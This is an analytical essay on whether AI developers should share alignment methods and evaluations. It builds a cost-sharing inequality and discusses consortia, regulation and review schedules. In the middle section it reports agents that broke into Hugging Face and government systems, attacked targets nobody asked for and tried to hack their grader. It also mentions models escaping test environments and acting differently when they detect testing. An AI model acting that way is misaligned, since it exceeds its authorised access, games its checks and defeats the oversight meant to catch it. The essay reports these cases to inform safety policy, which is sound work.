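The sharing inequality treats a rival only as a competitor for customers. An AI developer can also lose money when a rival's model causes serious harm, because new restrictions, lawsuits or public distrust may affect the whole industry. Let E be the benefit to a firm when its rivals' models are safer because they have the shared result. As an illustration, a firm then shares if

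C(1 − 1/n) + E > A

A firm can estimate E by adding up the reductions in each rival's chance of a serious accident and multiplying the total by what such an accident would cost the firm.

Suppose, hypothetically, that four developers need the same set of evaluations, which costs $20 million, and that owning it alone would be worth $5 million to a firm (A). Splitting the cost saves each firm $15 million, so they share even if E is zero. If the evaluations also cut each of three rivals' chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point, and a rival's accident would cost the firm $6 billion, E is $18 million, which exceeds A even without the savings from splitting the cost. A firm that had already paid for the whole set would still gain by giving it away, which may be one reason developers publish some safety research without any consortium.

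Now suppose that a training method costs $40 million and also improves the product, so that owning it alone is worth $200 million. Splitting the cost saves $30 million. If the method cuts each rival's chance of an accident by one percentage point, E is $180 million, so sharing is worth $210 million, slightly more than keeping the method. But nobody has measured how much an accident would cost the firm, and if the loss were $5 billion instead of $6 billion, the value of sharing would fall to $180 million and the firm would keep the method to itself.

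It also depends on whether rivals use the method. *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that without strong policy work, cautious developers adopt safety measures and slow down while reckless ones carry on. If one of the three rivals ignores the method, E falls to $120 million and the firm no longer shares. If that rival instead takes only the product improvement, moves faster, and becomes one percentage point more likely to have an accident, E falls to $60 million. With enough such rivals, E would be negative.

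Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that help developers cooperate on safety. Three correspond roughly to the inequality: large shared gains, a small advantage from not cooperating when others do, and large shared losses if no one cooperates. The inequality omits the other two, trust and limited exposure to a partner that does not reciprocate. In the training example, a firm that paid the full cost and then gave the method away would be $20 million worse off than if it had kept the method, but a firm that split the cost would be $10 million better off. To split the cost, the firm needs to trust its partners to pay their part.

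E includes only the firm's own losses. If an accident mostly harmed the public, developers would share less than would be best for everyone, even if each calculated perfectly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows why E may be large. During a test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. Ball, citing Amodei's essay, reports that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's models also compromised IT systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments.

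The incident soon affected other developers. Amodei, who runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, cited it as one of two reasons to slow the whole industry. It also made the plans for a standards authority more urgent, according to 李. In November California's governor published recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such rules would apply equally to developers whose models had never escaped.

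The financial evidence is weaker. Four months after the attack, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, so investors evidently did not think OpenAI's accident had ruined its competitors. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei said no specific incident was the cause. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, although California had recently passed two laws on independent checks. A worse accident could cost the industry far more, but developers can only guess how much.

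It is also unclear whether sharing alignment methods would have prevented the attack. Better isolation of the test might have been enough. E is large only if rivals' accidents are expensive and the shared work makes them less likely.

### Should developers share alignment methods?

The argument for sharing is that a developer can be harmed by models it does not control. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it matters that even the less careful developers have good methods. Felstead adds that exchanging methods avoids repeated work and raises the minimum standard across the industry. Independent researchers would also benefit, because they currently have to guess what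 the companies have already done.

Sharing could also help smaller developers. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that Amodei's proposed rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Free tests and methods would reduce those costs, though a small company would still need staff to use them.

One argument against treating alignment work as precompetitive is that many alignment methods improve products. A company that has to give them away may invest less in them, and each improvement may speed up the development of models that nobody yet knows how to control. Sharing evaluations carries some of the same risk, since a test for a dangerous ability can alert rivals to a commercially useful one. Audits and staff background checks reveal much less that rivals could use.

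The small gaps between developers support arguments both for and against sharing methods. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI, so a modest boost from a shared method might change which company leads. But a company that keeps a method secret may have it to itself for only a few months before someone else finds it.

There is some evidence that developers withhold safety research for commercial reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a Financial Times report of April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance there when publishing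 research that drew attention to extreme risks. But Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on such risks, though he acknowledged that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. A senior Anthropic researcher said colleagues were generally very free to publish but had to consider the effort involved.

These statements come from a handful of people, and the post itself concludes that most work probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time. The post's comparison with self-driving cars is better documented. In interviews that Sandhaus and colleagues published in April 2025, people in that industry said they kept safety knowledge private because it gave their companies a competitive edge, and they were reluctant to share crash data. Companies do not automatically treat safety research as precompetitive, even when crashes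 make its value obvious.

Outsiders struggle to tell a security concern from a commercial one, since either can lead a company to withhold the same paper. The post suggests letting independent auditors see unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. A company that worries only about attackers should find this fairly easy to accept, provided the auditors are secure.

The case for sharing is stronger for methods that check a model's behaviour than for methods that produce it. Sharing a check usually gives up less competitive advantage, and a rival can use it without copying the product. The exception is a training method that greatly reduces the risk of a catastrophe, because the public would have a strong interest in every developer using it, regardless of its effect on sales.

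### What chips and drugs cannot teach

The histories of the chip and drug industries help predict what AI firms will share, but AI differs from both in ways that affect how firms could share it.

Chipmakers could pay for research on EUV lithography and then buy the results from ASML. AI developers have common suppliers of chips and computing power, but no supplier sells alignment methods to all of them. Competing companies hold these methods, which can spread only if the companies share them with rivals or publish them. Independent evaluators such as METR can pass on knowledge of how to test models, but they do not build the models. A company that sold AI tests might object to giving them away, much as LabCorp would have objected to sharing its assays.

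No regulator yet accepts AI evaluations in the way that drug regulators qualify biomarkers. Developers therefore lack one of the drug companies' main reasons for sharing. California may eventually supply it. The two laws it recently signed set up a framework for organisations that verify AI safety and a register of AI auditors, and the November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards. If the state accepted a shared evaluation as evidence, developers would gain from its acceptance as well as from safer rivals, and the condition for sharing would become

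C(1 − 1/n) + E + G > A

where G is again the expected gain from wider acceptance.

Even a willing regulator would have a harder task than the FDA did. Researchers could check a kidney marker by looking at the animal's kidney under a microscope. Nobody has an equally direct way to check a model's aims, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI saw signs of this in Astra. A shared evaluation could therefore become an accepted standard while missing the failures that matter most.

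AI also changes much faster. An AI consortium that took 19 months to start, as the SNP Consortium did, might end up working on models that its members no longer used. A consortium would do better to begin with a short agreement on a single test and add to it later.

### When to redraw the line

Each decision to share or withhold should have an expiry date, because the answers will change. Signatories of the White House accord agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Developers could review the table in February 2027, once they know what those standards contain, and then every six months, because a yearly review would be too slow for companies that are only a few months apart.

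Developers should set the review dates in advance. If they held a review whenever one of them was about to launch a model, calling the meeting would reveal the launch.

Some events should prompt an earlier review. Any of the following would be a reason to share more:

- A serious incident occurs that a withheld method might have prevented.
- A regulator agrees to accept a shared evaluation as evidence of safety.
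- Several developers have discovered the same method independently, so that keeping it secret no longer gives any of them much advantage.

Other events would be reasons to share less, or to move work from open publication to a closed group:

- A shared method turns out to have made models substantially more capable.
- Test questions have entered training data.
- Attackers are using something that developers disclosed.

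The boundary of precompetitive work would shift if a supplier began selling good tests to every developer. The consortium could then stop writing its own tests and work on something nobody sells.

An independent evaluator would have to help spot these events, because a company has little reason to report that its secret might have prevented a rival's accident. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successor. If Congress adopted this rule, an evaluator could use the wait to check whether shared tests still worked on the new model, without telling competitors that the model existed.

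### Checking the proposal for both abuses

The proposal leaves each developer free to decide when to release a model and how safe or capable to make it. Reviews would cover what to share, and any discussion of release dates would have to be stopped. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce debate disagreed about whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection, but the proposal does not depend on the answer. A common evaluation should set a minimum that any developer can exceed, and companies outside the group should be able to use the evaluation wherever security allows.

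If developers declared all alignment work precompetitive, they might stop trying to be safer than one another, much as two car makers could agree to leave off a pollution control to save money. They should therefore apply the label only to particular results and never promise to stop competing on safety. A developer that finds a better method should be free to use it at once and advertise the improvement, even if it later shares the method.

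The proposal is more vulnerable to the other abuse, in which firms give the consortium only work they don't want. The table makes it easy for a developer to share reporting formats and old tests while withholding anything that would change a rival's model. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that new bodies would solve the problem and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry.

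Partners in a joint project can check how each developer assigns its staff. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its training and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. If a developer makes a similar change internally but sends nobody of similar ability to the joint project, its partners should ask why. An evaluator with employee-level access could also compare the tests a company shares with the ones it uses to decide whether to release its own models. If they are very different, the company is probably keeping the better ones for itself.
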